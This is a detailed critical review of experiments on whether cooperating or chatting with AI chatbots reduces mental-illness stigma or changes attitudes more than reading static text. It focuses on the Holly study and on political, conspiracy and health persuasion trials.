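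In a second experiment in the thesis, which had 867 participants and added the topic of free trade, Sheen asked people a week later what they remembered of the chat. Those who remembered it more vividly had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument was unrelated to attitude change. The experience of the chat may therefore have mattered more than its facts. But Sheen did not vary how vivid the chat was, so people may also have found it more memorable because their minds had changed.

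### The survey of ChatGPT users

*As Effective as You Perceive It*, a 2025 survey of 73 ChatGPT users, is a much weaker kind of evidence. It examined how stigma was related to how effective users believed ChatGPT to be. Edith Cowan University in Australia nevertheless titled its news release *AI chatbots could help reduce mental health stigma*. In Scimex's copy of the release, one of the researchers, Professor Dickson, says that "perceptions of support can help reduce stigma".

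The survey did not measure change, so it cannot show that ChatGPT reduced worry about stigma. People who worry less about stigma may use ChatGPT more openly, benefit more from it and rate it as more effective. The sample was also only 73 people, so the 95% confidence interval around a weak correlation extends about 0.23 in either direction.

The release is also about a different problem from the storytelling experiments. Dickson describes AI as a possible bridge for people who face barriers because of stigma, whereas the experiments tried to change the attitudes of people who might put up those barriers. A person's self-stigma could fall after they use ChatGPT while their public stigma stays the same.

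## An experiment comparing cooperation with a chatbot and reading from it

Song and colleagues added a joint task to a chatbot that tells a story. Their experiment is the most direct comparison so far between cooperating with a chatbot about mental illness and reading what it sends. Stigma fell in every group, and it fell about as much among students who only read as among those who cooperated.

### Two weeks with Holly

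The 84 students came from local universities and were 23 years old on average. None reported a current mental illness or was in counselling. They could earn US$85 by doing a short daily task with a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram for two weeks. The chatbot played Holly, a student with depression, though it told them at the start that it was not human. Six students missed too many tasks, which left 78 for the analysis.

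A script set the main course of each chat. The language model GPT-3.5 made the exchange more natural by replying to what students typed, under instructions to be friendly and use fewer than 40 words. It was a leading model when Song and colleagues ran the study, but current models are far more capable.

On odd-numbered days, students made small talk with Holly, heard part of her story, answered questions about it and then did a learning task that differed between the groups. The seven parts of the story covered her studies, her job, her relationship, her friends, her family, strangers and being alone. On even-numbered days, the chatbot asked more questions about the previous day's story, including whether students agreed that someone with an illness cannot find love.

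Every group therefore got Holly's story and two weeks of conversation with her, even the group that was supposed to receive only information. So the experiment tests what a reading task or a joint task adds to a narrative chatbot. If the story and the small talk caused most of the change in attitudes, the groups would change by similar amounts even if cooperation and reading have quite different effects on their own.

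### The three learning tasks

The reading group received passages about mental illness from the US National Institutes of Health. Each was 110 to 140 words long, so students read fewer than 1,000 words of this material in two weeks. The chatbot asked whether they had finished, stated the main point and moved on.

A second group (cell A in the four-cell table) received the same passages about mental illness as the reading group (cell B) and summarised them with the chatbot. A third group (cell C) used the chatbot to summarise passages about sleep from the same institutes. The experiment had no group for cell D, in which people would have read about sleep without a joint task.

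Song and colleagues adapted the joint task from research on cooperative learning, including the 1991 experiment in which students worked with a supposed former mental patient. Both partners have the passage. One, the recaller, summarises it, and the other, the listener, corrects the summary.

When the student was the recaller, GPT-3.5 compared her summary with the original. If it judged the summary inadequate, the chatbot told her what to improve and asked for a new version. It then praised whatever she sent, good or bad. When the chatbot was the recaller, it wrote a summary and asked what she thought. If she suggested a change, such as adding how common mental illness is, it revised the summary. Each task had one round with the student as recaller and one with the chatbot, and ended with the chatbot showing her the final summary. The student summarised first on four of the seven days and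 the chatbot on the other three.

This is a mild form of cooperation. Neither partner lost anything if the summary was poor, and after one correction the student's effort made no difference to the response. Song and colleagues point out that their results may not apply to tasks where people rely on a chatbot and lose something when it makes errors.

The groups differed in more than the joint task. The chatbot told the reading group that it wanted to share some knowledge with them, and told the group summarising the same passages that it wanted to learn together with them. Students who wrote summaries also spent longer on the study. They averaged 13.6 minutes a day with the passages on mental illness and 13.2 with those on sleep, compared with 10.2 in the reading group. If cooperation had changed attitudes more than reading did, the extra time could have been the reason.

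Song and colleagues balanced the groups on gender and initial social distance but do not mention assigning students at random. Without random assignment, there is less reason to expect that the groups were alike in other ways.

### Social distance fell by similar amounts

These were the average scores on the social distance scale, which runs from 0 to 21:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
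| Reading about mental illness (B) | 11.50 | 8.54 | −2.96 |
| Joint summaries about mental illness (A) | 11.58 | 8.92 | −2.66 |
| Joint summaries about sleep (C) | 11.45 | 9.00 | −2.45 |

Scores fell significantly over time (p < 0.001). The average fall across all 78 students was about 2.7 points, or roughly three quarters of the standard deviation of individual scores. That would be close to a large effect by the usual convention, but it compares students with their own starting point. Song and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, either in overall scores or in how scores changed over time.

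The cooperating students improved slightly less than those given information alone (A − B = 2.66 − 2.96 = −0.30 points). Adding relevant passages to cooperation made a difference in the expected direction (A − C = 2.66 − 2.45 = 0.21 points). Both differences are tiny on a 21-point scale.

They are also imprecise. Calculating a confidence interval requires the standard deviation of the change scores, which Song and colleagues do not report, but a rough value is easy to get. If scores have a standard deviation of s in both surveys, and the correlation between a student's two scores is r, the change scores have a standard deviation of

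s × √(2(1 − r)).

Here s is about 3.6. If r is 0.5, the square root is 1, so the change scores also have a standard deviation of about 3.6. With 25 students in the reading group and 27 in the group summarising the same passages, the standard error of the difference between the groups' mean changes is 3.6 × √(1/25 + 1/27), or about 1.0.

The cooperating group changed by −2.66 and the reading group by −2.96. Subtracting the reading group's change from the cooperating group's gives +0.30, where a positive number means that cooperation did worse. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about −1.7 to +2.3. A stronger correlation would narrow the interval. For example, an r of 0.7 would give about −1.3 to +1.9.

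The experiment gives no sign that cooperation helped, but it doesn't rule out a useful benefit. An extra fall of 1.7 points would be more than half of the reading group's fall and nearly half a standard deviation, which is larger than many of the effects of anti-stigma programmes. The data are evidence against cooperation being far better than reading when people also hear a personal story.

Song and colleagues chose a statistical test that made it harder to detect a difference. They used the Scheirer–Ray–Hare test, which ranks all the scores and compares the ranks, because the survey scores did not follow a normal distribution. That is a reasonable concern, but the test treats the scores before and after the study as if they came from different people, instead of comparing each student's later scores with their own earlier ones.

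Feys, in *Nonparametric Tests for the Interaction in Two-way Factorial Designs Using R*, writes that most statisticians would prefer analysis of covariance for this kind of design. This method compares the groups' final scores after adjusting for each person's starting score, and it can also be used with ranks. The three groups began within 0.13 points of each other on social distance, so the adjustment would hardly change the estimate. Under the same assumptions, it would narrow the interval to about −1.4 to +2.1, which still includes a moderate benefit.

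### Fear, danger and coercion

The students also completed the Attribution Questionnaire, with Holly in place of Harry. Ratings of dangerousness, fear, segregation and avoidance fell significantly across the three groups. As with social distance, there was no sign that cooperation caused the improvement. Song and colleagues report no significant fall for the other five subscales.

Coercion was the exception. Its three items ask whether Holly should have to take her medication, get treatment against her will and live in a group home. On a scale from 1 to 9, the averages were:

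| Group | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading about mental illness (B) | 4.12 | 3.32 | −0.80 |
| Joint summaries about mental illness (A) | 5.17 | 4.41 | −0.76 |
| Joint summaries about sleep (C) | 4.17 | 4.65 | +0.48 |

Song and colleagues report a significant effect of group (p < 0.01) and conclude that coercion fell among students who had material on mental illness and rose among those who had material on sleep. But a group effect compares the groups' scores averaged over both surveys, so it can be significant even if nobody changes. The students who summarised passages about mental illness had the highest average, 4.79, mainly because they already scored about a point higher than the others before they met Holly.

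The follow-up tests have the same problem. They showed a difference between the reading group and both other groups, including the group that summarised the same passages, even though that group's coercion scores had fallen by almost exactly as much as the reading group's.

The reading group and the sleep group started with almost the same average score and ended 1.33 points apart, about three times the standard error of that gap. A difference this large is unlikely to be pure chance, although the evidence is weaker because this was the most striking result among nine subscales. The two groups also differed in both task and topic, so the gap can't be attributed to the task alone.

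The two groups that wrote summaries were treated the same except for the topic, and their final scores were close, at 4.41 and 4.65. Their changes look very different because one group started much higher, and part of its fall could be regression to the mean. The coercion result is therefore a reason to check for harm when a chatbot's task is unrelated to its story, but it is not firm evidence that such a task causes harm.

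Song and colleagues suggest that the rise occurred either because the sleep group read nothing about recovery and so came to see Holly as responsible for her situation, or because she summarised so well that her depression seemed to be under her control. The second explanation would also predict a rise among students who summarised passages about mental illness, since they thought her at least as competent as the sleep group did. The information about recovery may have cancelled out that rise, but the experiment did not test this. Song and colleagues also report that blame rose in the sleep group, but they give no average scores or test result for it.

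### Cooperation changed how students saw Holly

The joint task did raise students' ratings of the chatbot's intelligence. On a seven-point scale, students rated it 5.59 after summarising passages on mental illness with it and 5.51 after summarising passages on sleep with it. The reading group rated it 4.98, significantly lower than both.

The likeability results are less consistent. Song and colleagues write that both cooperating groups rated Holly as more likeable than the reading group did, but the only significant difference was between the sleep group (5.28) and the reading group (4.61). The experiment therefore provides no clear evidence that cooperating on the relevant passages made Holly more likeable.

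Ratings of rapport did not differ significantly between the groups. This is surprising because the nine rapport items included questions about whether Holly was receptive to feedback and whether she and the student had worked towards a common goal, which the joint task was meant to provide. Either the task provided less of this than intended, or the small talk had already made the reading group feel that Holly was a partner.

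Students who cooperated also showed empathy more often when replying to her story, for example by saying they were sorry to hear about her troubles. Song and colleagues found empathy in 39% of messages from the reading group, 58% from the group that summarised passages on mental illness and 49% from the sleep group. Both cooperating groups differed significantly from the reading group, but not from each other (p = 0.064).

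These p-values are too small because the test treated every message as independent. The reading group sent 229 messages, about nine per student, and a student who is kind in one message will probably be kind in the next. The difference between 39% and 58% may well remain significant in a test that accounts for this, but the difference between 39% and 49% was only just significant and might not.

If the extra empathy is real, it is the most interesting result about what cooperation does. In research on contact between people, empathy is one of the main ways contact lowers prejudice. Here cooperation seems to have increased empathy by half among students who read about mental illness, but their social distance fell no further. The extra benefit may have been too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Or students may have felt more warmly toward Holly without feeling any differently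 about living near or working with someone who has depression.

### What students said about working with her

Song and colleagues interviewed 41 of the students, 14 from each of the two groups that had material on mental illness and 13 from the sleep group. Only students who had completed every task were eligible, so the interviews probably overrepresent those who enjoyed the study or took it seriously.

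Eleven of the 14 students who had summarised passages on mental illness felt equal in status to Holly, compared with nine of 13 in the sleep group and six of 14 in the reading group. The cooperating students mostly attributed this to the exchange of ideas. Those in the reading group pointed to the conversations before the task and praised Holly for remembering what they had told her. Some people can evidently see a chatbot as an equal without doing a joint task with it.

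Most interviewees in the reading group denied that they had cooperated with Holly. One said that Holly had prepared the materials and the participant only had to read them and answer questions. Among students who had summarised the same passages, 11 of 14 felt that they were cooperating, but they had different ideas about the goal. Four thought they were helping Holly with her depression by learning about it, while three mentioned producing better summaries.

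In the sleep group, only five of 13 participants thought they shared a goal with Holly. Some found it strange that a student with depression was acting like a tutor. One said there was "no motivation to cooperate" because nobody explained what the summaries were for.

Song and colleagues define cooperation as a common goal plus joint work, and most of the interviewees who worked on sleep experienced only the joint work. The sleep group is therefore a weak test of what cooperation does without relevant information. A better test would give students an unrelated task that Holly has an obvious reason to care about, such as revising for an exam she is also taking.

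Holly's competence puzzled people too. In her story she was struggling at work and in her studies, but in the joint task she wrote accurate summaries and gave sensible feedback. Some students took this as evidence against the stereotype that people with depression are not capable. But one decided that Holly must lack confidence, since she did the task without errors and still felt inferior to her friends. Another noticed that during the task she talked positively about seeking help, but in her story she showed no sign of doing so.

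Someone who meets a real student with depression may face the same puzzle, but can ask about it or see how the student does over time. With Holly, the contradiction came from the design, which combined scripted struggles with a language model's competence.

In the interviews, the strongest support for cooperation concerns responsibility for Holly's depression. Eleven of 14 students who had summarised passages on mental illness attributed it to outside causes such as her circumstances, compared with six of 14 who had only read them. Restating the material may have helped students absorb it. But with so few interviewees, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The groups were equally likely to mention causes within Holly's control, so the cooperating students had added outside causes to their explanations without dropping the ones she could control.

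### The group that was left out

Song and colleagues left out group D, which would have read about sleep, for two main reasons. Under the contact hypothesis, positive, cooperative interaction lowers stigma, and reading about sleep does not provide that interaction. Earlier studies of contact between people had also found this kind of condition ineffective.

The first reason would also apply to the students who read about mental illness, who did not cooperate either, yet their social distance fell more than anyone's. The second does not account for a difference between the experiments. In the 1991 study, the students who worked in silence heard no personal story from their partner. In this one, students in D would still have heard about Holly's depression for two weeks and talked with her about it. Holly would therefore have been a narrative chatbot, a type that Lee and colleagues had already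 found in 2023 could reduce some kinds of stigma.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the missing group. With the measured falls in social distance, the interaction (A − B − C + D) is

2.66 − 2.96 − 2.45 + D = D − 2.75.

If D had been zero, as the argument for leaving it out implies, the interaction would be −2.75 points. Cooperation would have reduced social distance by 2.45 points when the passages were about sleep, but not at all when they were about mental illness. Reading about mental illness would have had a large effect on its own and almost none when combined with cooperation. This could happen if either cooperation or reading about mental illness were enough to produce all the possible change, but average scores were still around 9 on a scale that goes down to 0, so they had room to fall further.

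Now suppose that social distance in D would have fallen by about 2.75 points. The interaction would be zero, neither the passages nor the joint task would have made much difference, and the falls would come from what the groups shared. This seems the more natural explanation of three nearly equal falls, but only the missing group could have tested it. Adding that group would have taken another 26 students, who would have cost about $2,200 at $85 each. Song and colleagues list the missing group as a limitation that may restrict what the study can show.

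### Why everyone may have improved

Even the shared story and conversations may not explain the whole fall, because students rated a somewhat different Holly in each survey. Before the first survey, they read a paragraph about a 22-year-old recently diagnosed with major depression. She had trouble concentrating, could not do much housework, felt angry without knowing why and had thoughts of harming herself. The second survey had no such paragraph, and students rated the Holly they had got to know.

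Someone who would hesitate to leave a child for a few hours with the woman in that paragraph might be less worried about a friendly acquaintance who writes good summaries, even if their view of depression hadn't changed. To avoid this problem, Song and colleagues could have shown the same paragraph both times, or asked both times about a person with depression whom the chatbot had never mentioned.

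The experiment also had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much scores would have changed between the two surveys anyway. Social distance hardly changed in Fong and Mak's ordinary-day groups, but those people rated the same kind of target each time, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of replacing the paragraph with an acquaintance.

Most of the social distance items ask about "someone like Holly", which students could take to mean someone with depression, someone friendly and clever, or even a chatbot. Song and colleagues chose to ask about Holly because a specific person makes the questions feel more real. They expected a better impression of her to carry over to people with mental illness in general, but they acknowledge that researchers disagree about this. They note that a 2001 study by Patrick Corrigan and others, which asked about people with mental illness in general,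 found weaker results than a 2003 study that asked about one person. An improvement of 2.7 points toward Holly may therefore come with a smaller improvement toward people with mental illness as a group, or none.

The paper's appendix also prints the answers to the social distance scale in reverse, with 0 as "definitely not willing". If students had seen and scored the scale that way, falling scores would mean growing stigma. The reversed order is almost certainly a misprint, because the main text gives the usual order, and ratings of fear, dangerousness and avoidance also fell.

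The closing survey came at the end of the two weeks, with no later follow-up, so the experiment cannot show whether the improvement lasted. A joint task may help people keep a new attitude even if it doesn't change the attitude more at first.

Students also did not take a quiz on the passages. In the interviews, nearly everyone who had received material on mental illness reported learning from it, whether they had read it (12 of 14) or summarised it (13 of 14), but people are not always good judges of how much they have learned. A quiz could have separated two explanations of the main result. The students who wrote summaries may have learned more than the readers without the extra knowledge making them more accepting. Or they may have learned no more than the readers, in which case the summarising task did not work as intended.

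### The claim that cooperation did better

Song and colleagues' measurements of stigma do not support two of their claims. They write in their conclusion that cooperation showed "overall effectiveness in stigma reduction compared to information-dissemination methods", and they suggest that a chatbot combining educational material with a joint task would be especially effective. But social distance fell slightly more in the reading group, coercion fell by the same amount in both groups that had the relevant material, and no significant group-by-time effect favoured cooperation.

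The claim has more support if it is about the experience of using the chatbot. Students who cooperated thought Holly was more intelligent, probably answered her with more empathy, and more often felt that they were her equals. A designer who wants people to keep using an anti-stigma chatbot might value this. But these students were paid to finish, so the study did not test whether cooperation keeps people coming back. Cooperating also took about a third more time.

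Holly both supplied the passages and worked on them, which made her seem like a teacher to some students. Song and colleagues suggest that a second experiment would be more informative if a separate chatbot handed out the material, so that Holly and the student started from the same position.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment yet. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure is not destigmatization*, count it among four studies in which AI systems designed to reduce stigma appeared to do so. They argue that the improvement comes from designed elements such as contact with a character, education and emotional engagement, not from merely using AI. This is plausible, but the Holly experiment cannot show which of those elements matters, because every group had contact with her.

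Chen and colleagues also warn against treating people's openness with a chatbot as evidence that stigma has fallen. Someone may tell a chatbot about their depression because it cannot reject them, and still expect other people to reject them. The empathic messages to Holly warrant similar caution, because being kind to a chatbot takes little effort and carries no social risk, and may not predict how someone treats a depressed flatmate.

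*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares its first and last authors with the Holly study, reports a related experiment with 83 people. Participants prepared for an online discussion of a social issue with a chatbot that opposed their views, supported them or stayed balanced. Those who used the opposing chatbot trusted it less but changed their opinions more. No group only read information, so the experiment does not show what conversation or cooperation adds. It is another case in which the chatbot that people responded to most favourably was not the one that changed their attitudes most.

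The GroupEnvoy study by Hata and colleagues is the closest later test of the original question. They gave people the same material about another social group through either a chatbot or a document, and also found no significant group-by-time effect.

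## Whether talking with a chatbot changes attitudes more than reading

Every student in the Holly experiment talked with the chatbot for two weeks, so the results can't show what talking adds to reading. Several larger experiments test this by comparing a chat with a fixed text on the same subject. They cover political opinions, conspiracy theories, genetically modified food, the environment and health decisions, but not stigma.

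In all of these experiments, the chatbot tries to persuade people instead of working with them on a joint task. It argues for a conclusion the researchers chose in advance, or steers people toward it. Experiments that compare static text with autocomplete, in which an AI suggests words as people write, are closer to cooperation. The persuasion experiments are still relevant because any advantage of cooperation over reading may come partly from the conversation.

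A clean test would give both groups the same facts and arguments and the same amount of time with them. None of these experiments does all of that.

### Chats against a 200-word political message

The largest comparison is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. People rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100, before and after the session. Some chatted with a language model instructed to persuade them. In two of the experiments, others read a 200-word persuasive message that a model had written.

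Chatting with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 points more than reading its message, a 41% larger effect. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These results imply that GPT-4o's message changed opinions by about 7.2 points and the chat by about 10.1, compared with about 6.9 and 10.5 for GPT-4.5. People who read for about a minute therefore changed their opinions roughly two thirds as much as people who chatted.

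Hackenburg and colleagues say their results "conclusively demonstrate" that conversation has a larger immediate effect than a static message. That is fair for messages of this length. But the average chat had seven turns and lasted nine minutes, and its facts could differ from those in the message, so we can't tell how well a text with as much material as the chat would have worked.

The extra time may itself be an advantage of chatting. Participants could stop after two turns and still receive their full payment, but most continued. Someone who would give up on a nine-minute essay might be willing to argue with a chatbot for that long. This matters when choosing between the two formats, even if the essay would have worked as well on people who finished it.

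One month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of the GPT-4o chats remained. This effect was measured against a control group, not against people who read the message, so it doesn't show whether the advantage over reading lasted. If the effect of the message faded at the same rate, the chats' advantage would have shrunk from 2.94 points to a little over one.

### Conspiracy theories in the days after a shooting

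*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run shortly after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis included 472 people in the first and 1,042 in the second, all of whom leaned toward a conspiracy theory about the event. Each person explained their view in their own words, an AI summarised it, and the person rated their confidence that the summary was true from 0 to 100.

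Half of the participants then chatted for at least five rounds with Google's Gemini, which was instructed to talk them out of the theory. A quarter read a list of 15 fact-checked pieces of information about the event, with citations. The rest debated with the chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions. These groups match A, B and C of the four-cell table, with conversation in place of joint work. As in the Holly experiment, there was no group D, which would have read about something unrelated.

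Confidence in the theory fell most among those who discussed it with the chatbot. These were the differences between that group and the other two:

| Event | Compared with the fact list | Compared with the cats-and-dogs chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump shooting | 5.60 points (d = 0.32) | 6.95 points (d = 0.38) |
| Kirk assassination | 6.48 points (d = 0.35) | 7.48 points (d = 0.37) |

The 0.38 is the difference between a conversation about the shooting and one about pets. The advantage of talking over reading was slightly smaller, at 0.32. Subtracting one column from the other shows that the list did only 1.0 to 1.4 points better than a chat about pets. The static text therefore had almost no effect here, whereas the static message in the UK experiments had most of the chat's effect.

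The chatbot's advantage over the list of facts didn't come from knowing much more. The model's training data ended before the Trump shooting, so its only source on the event was a set of facts from news reports that the researchers gave it. In the Kirk experiment it could also search the web to verify facts. But the chatbot also argued, while the list gave people facts and left them to draw their own conclusions. After the Trump shooting, when little was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence than in earlier chats about famous conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution about what was still unknown, asked people to reflect, and recommended credible sources. In one chat it pointed out that incomplete transparency is different from a deliberate cover-up, which a leaflet could also do. The experiments therefore show that a chat with arguments worked better than a list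 of facts, but a written argument might have narrowed the difference.

The result also depended on the question. For belief in a cover-up, the chat's advantage over the list was 3.20 points after the Trump shooting, just short of significant (p = 0.054), and 5.92 points after the Kirk assassination. For trust in the official explanation, the chat had no significant advantage over the list in either experiment.

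Dropout makes the first experiment's result somewhat less certain. Thirty-two people left during the debunking chat, while nobody assigned to the list did. Costello and colleagues cautiously counted everyone who left as unchanged. Under worst-case assumptions about who left, the chat's advantage over the list was no longer statistically significant after the Trump shooting, but it remained significant in the Kirk experiment. They surveyed participants again one to two months later about different events, but that analysis combined the fact-list group with the group that chatted about pets, so it doesn't show whether talking had a more lasting effect than reading.

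### The same facts in an essay, a chat and a game

Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, controlled the information much more tightly. They chose five arguments for recycling and five for using public transport, and paired each argument with a fact. One fact was that recycling aluminium saves up to 95% of the energy needed to produce new aluminium. Each participant got all five pairs on one topic in an essay, a chat or a text-based adventure game. Software tracked which facts came up, and people could normally end the chat or the game only after seeing all five.

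After the session, 79% of the chat group said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay group and 14% of the game group. The difference between the chat and essay groups was significant (p = 0.012). The three groups did not differ significantly in whether people became more convinced that recycling or using public transport is effective, or in whether they intended to do it more.

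Only 43 people took part in the analysis, so the 79% and 29% are 11 and 4 people out of 14. They also judged for themselves whether the session had changed them. That is weaker evidence than a change score, because someone who enjoyed a chat may overestimate how much it affected them. The chats averaged nearly ten minutes, while people could leave the essay much sooner. (The paper gives the minimum reading time as 60 seconds in one place and three minutes in another.)

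On a quiz the next day, the chat group answered an average of 2.93 out of five questions correctly, the game group 2.60 and the essay group 2.07. These differences were not statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the differences could easily be real. If they are, people may learn more from a chat than from another format containing the same facts.

### Experiments in which reading did as well

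The idea that chatbots might persuade better because they answer objections is older than ChatGPT. Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, wrote rebuttals to the most common arguments against genetically modified food. Some people saw all the arguments at once, and others used a chatbot to select those most relevant to them. Both groups became much more positive about the food, and there was no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the list. Both groups had access to the same arguments, so the information was closely matched. But selecting arguments is more like making choices on Fong and Mak's websites than having an open conversation, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that can respond to anything.

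Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested conversations with a language model. In experiments on immigration (1,862 people) and on social and political topics in schools (1,819 people), GPT-4 argued against what people already thought. It did so in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's background and views
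- a six-turn conversation in which it presented arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which it asked questions to bring out the person's own reasons for changing their mind

All four approaches typically shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but the motivational interview had no significant effect on views about immigration. The conversation with arguments did about as well as the single messages. The motivational interview was often the weakest, even though Argyle and colleagues had predicted it would do best.

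They also had both of the control groups that a four-cell comparison needs. One group read a message about board games, and the other chatted about them with an AI. The two groups' political attitudes did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that chatting with an AI about an unrelated subject changes those attitudes. The cats-and-dogs chat did not allow this comparison because it had no matching group that read a message.

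To check that the arguments were similar, the researchers had GPT-4o write a one-sentence summary of the core argument each person received. The summaries overlapped strongly across the four treatments, which is reasonable evidence that people received the same kind of argument, but one-sentence summaries can't show whether the conversations contained more facts. The tailored message is the fairest comparison for the conversations, because the model had information about the person's background in both cases.

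The motivational interview comes closest to separating conversation from information, because the model was instructed not to introduce new arguments. It is also the closest these two experiments come to cooperation, since the person supplies much of the material. Its poor results suggest that having people do the reasoning is not enough to change their minds about a divisive issue. However, drawing out people's reasons for agreeing with a position they reject is hard to do in six turns, and the person and the model still had no common goal.

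### Two trials about health decisions

The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) prevents most cancers that the virus causes, including cervical cancer. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents whose children were, or might be, unvaccinated to four groups. One group read government health materials of about 600 to 700 words. Two groups chatted with GPT-4o, which wrote in its usual style for one group and kept to three sentences per message for the other. The fourth group got no message. Parents in the first three groups had to spend at least three minutes reading or chatting.

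Parents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. Compared with no message, the effects were:

| Group | Words from chatbot or text | Effect immediately afterwards (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government materials | 589–680 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot, usual style | about 821 | 0.48 |
| Chatbot, short messages | about 373 | 0.33 |

The materials did at least as well as both chatbots, even though the chatbots had each parent's main reason for not vaccinating and everyone in a country got the same materials. The 95% confidence intervals for these effects extend about 0.17 in either direction, and a rough calculation suggests similar margins for the differences between the three groups. The usual chatbot could therefore have been slightly better than the materials or moderately worse, while the one with short messages was probably worse.

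At 45 days, only the materials still had a significant effect compared with no message (d = 0.17). This is limited evidence for reading over chatting, because it doesn't directly compare the materials with the chatbots. The results at 15 days also look erratic. The chatbot with short messages did better than no message and the usual chatbot did not, although the usual chatbot had the larger effect at first. No group reported more vaccinations at 15 or 45 days than parents who got no message.

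More parents also dropped out of the two chatbot groups, where 39 and 33 started the session but left without giving a final answer, compared with 9 in the group that read the materials. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically and found similar results when they analysed only parents with complete data.

They contrast their trial with another American one, in which a GPT-4 chatbot did better than a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure.

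A second trial comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation, because the same model wrote both the text and the chat. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who reported never having been screened for bowel cancer. GPT-4.1, given details such as the person's age and gender, either wrote them a single message or held a conversation in the style of a motivational interview. A third group read a patient summary from a medical journal, and a fourth read an unrelated short story. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on what they were given.

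Compared with the short story, the conversation raised people's intention to take a stool test by 13.8 points, the single message by 12.9 and the medical summary by 7.5. The conversation and the message did not differ significantly in their effect on people's intention to take a stool test or to have a colonoscopy, although people spent an average of three minutes longer on the conversation.

Sehgal and colleagues also tested whether the two formats were equivalent, a stricter test than failing to find a difference, but could not show that they were. For the stool test, the 90% confidence interval ran from the conversation being 3.1 points worse to 4.8 points better. An advantage as large as the one in the UK experiments is well within that range. For colonoscopy, the interval ran from 4.5 points worse to 1.9 points better, which leaves less room for a benefit.

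### Why the results differ

The experiments varied a good deal in what people read and in what differed besides the conversation:

| Experiment | Static text | What else differed | Did the chat do better? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200-word AI message | Facts, length, time | Yes, by 2.9 and 3.6 points |
| Costello and colleagues | 15 facts | Arguments, tailoring, time | Yes, by 5.6 and 6.5 points |
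| Alavi and colleagues | AI essay | Time | Only on importance |
| Altay and colleagues | List of rebuttals | Possibly the number read | No evidence of it |
| Argyle and colleagues | One AI message | Possibly facts, length, time | No evidence of it |
| Sehgal and colleagues (vaccination) | Government materials | Source, content, tailoring | No |
| Sehgal and colleagues (screening) | One AI message | Length, time | No significant difference |

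Spending more time with an argument probably helps only if the extra time brings something new. The UK experiments compared nine minutes of chat with about a minute of reading, while the two health trials set the same minimum time for both and found no advantage for chat. Those results fit the idea that people need longer with an argument. But in the screening trial, people spent nearly twice as long chatting as reading, and chatting and reading raised their intentions by about the same amount.

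A chatbot looks better when it is compared with a weak text. The list of facts about the Trump shooting made no argument, while the government materials on HPV were written to persuade parents and were about three times as long as the UK political messages. In the screening trial, the choice of text mattered more than whether people could reply to it. For the stool test, the AI's single message did about 5 points better than the medical summary, and the AI's conversation did 0.9 points better than the message. The message may have beaten the summary because it was tailored or because it was slightly easier to read. For colonoscopy, neither the message nor the conversation did significantly better than the summary.

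Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots changed opinions more when they used persuasion strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims. They randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies and counted the claims in more than 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. The most effective strategy, telling the model to focus on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Strategies that built on people's moral values, or that began by listening to their views at length, changed opinions less than that basic instruction.

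Across all conditions in the three experiments, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in how persuasive the AI was. Among models with a commercial developer's own training, it accounted for 75%.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a model to make up information increased its false claims without making it more persuasive.

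This suggests that chatting may have a larger effect because a nine-minute chat has room for more claims than a 200-word message. A rough calculation shows that the extra claims may not explain the whole gap. At 0.30 points per claim, a gap of 2.94 points would require about 10 more claims than the message contained, and a gap of 3.60 would require 12. The average conversation across all the models had only 5.6 claims, worth about 1.7 points even if the message had none. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than average, so the calculation doesn't rule the explanation out. The 0.30 figure also may not be the causal effect of adding a claim, because the strategies differed in more than their number of claims. Experiments that remove the facts from a conversation, such as those in *Just the Facts* (2026), test the role of facts more directly.

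Tailoring a chatbot's messages to someone's background seems to add little. In the UK experiments, giving the model personal information increased its effect by 0.43 points on average. In the American ones, the tailored message did no better than the generic one. Replying to a person's specific objection might matter more. The conspiracy experiments offer some support for this, because the chatbot could address the person's own theory and the list couldn't. After the Trump shooting, the chat's advantage over the list was larger for the person's own theory (5.60 points) than for the general question about a cover-up (3.20). After the Kirk assassination, the two advantages were much closer, at 6.48 and 5.92. But in the vaccination trial, the chatbots did no better even though they knew each parent's main objection.

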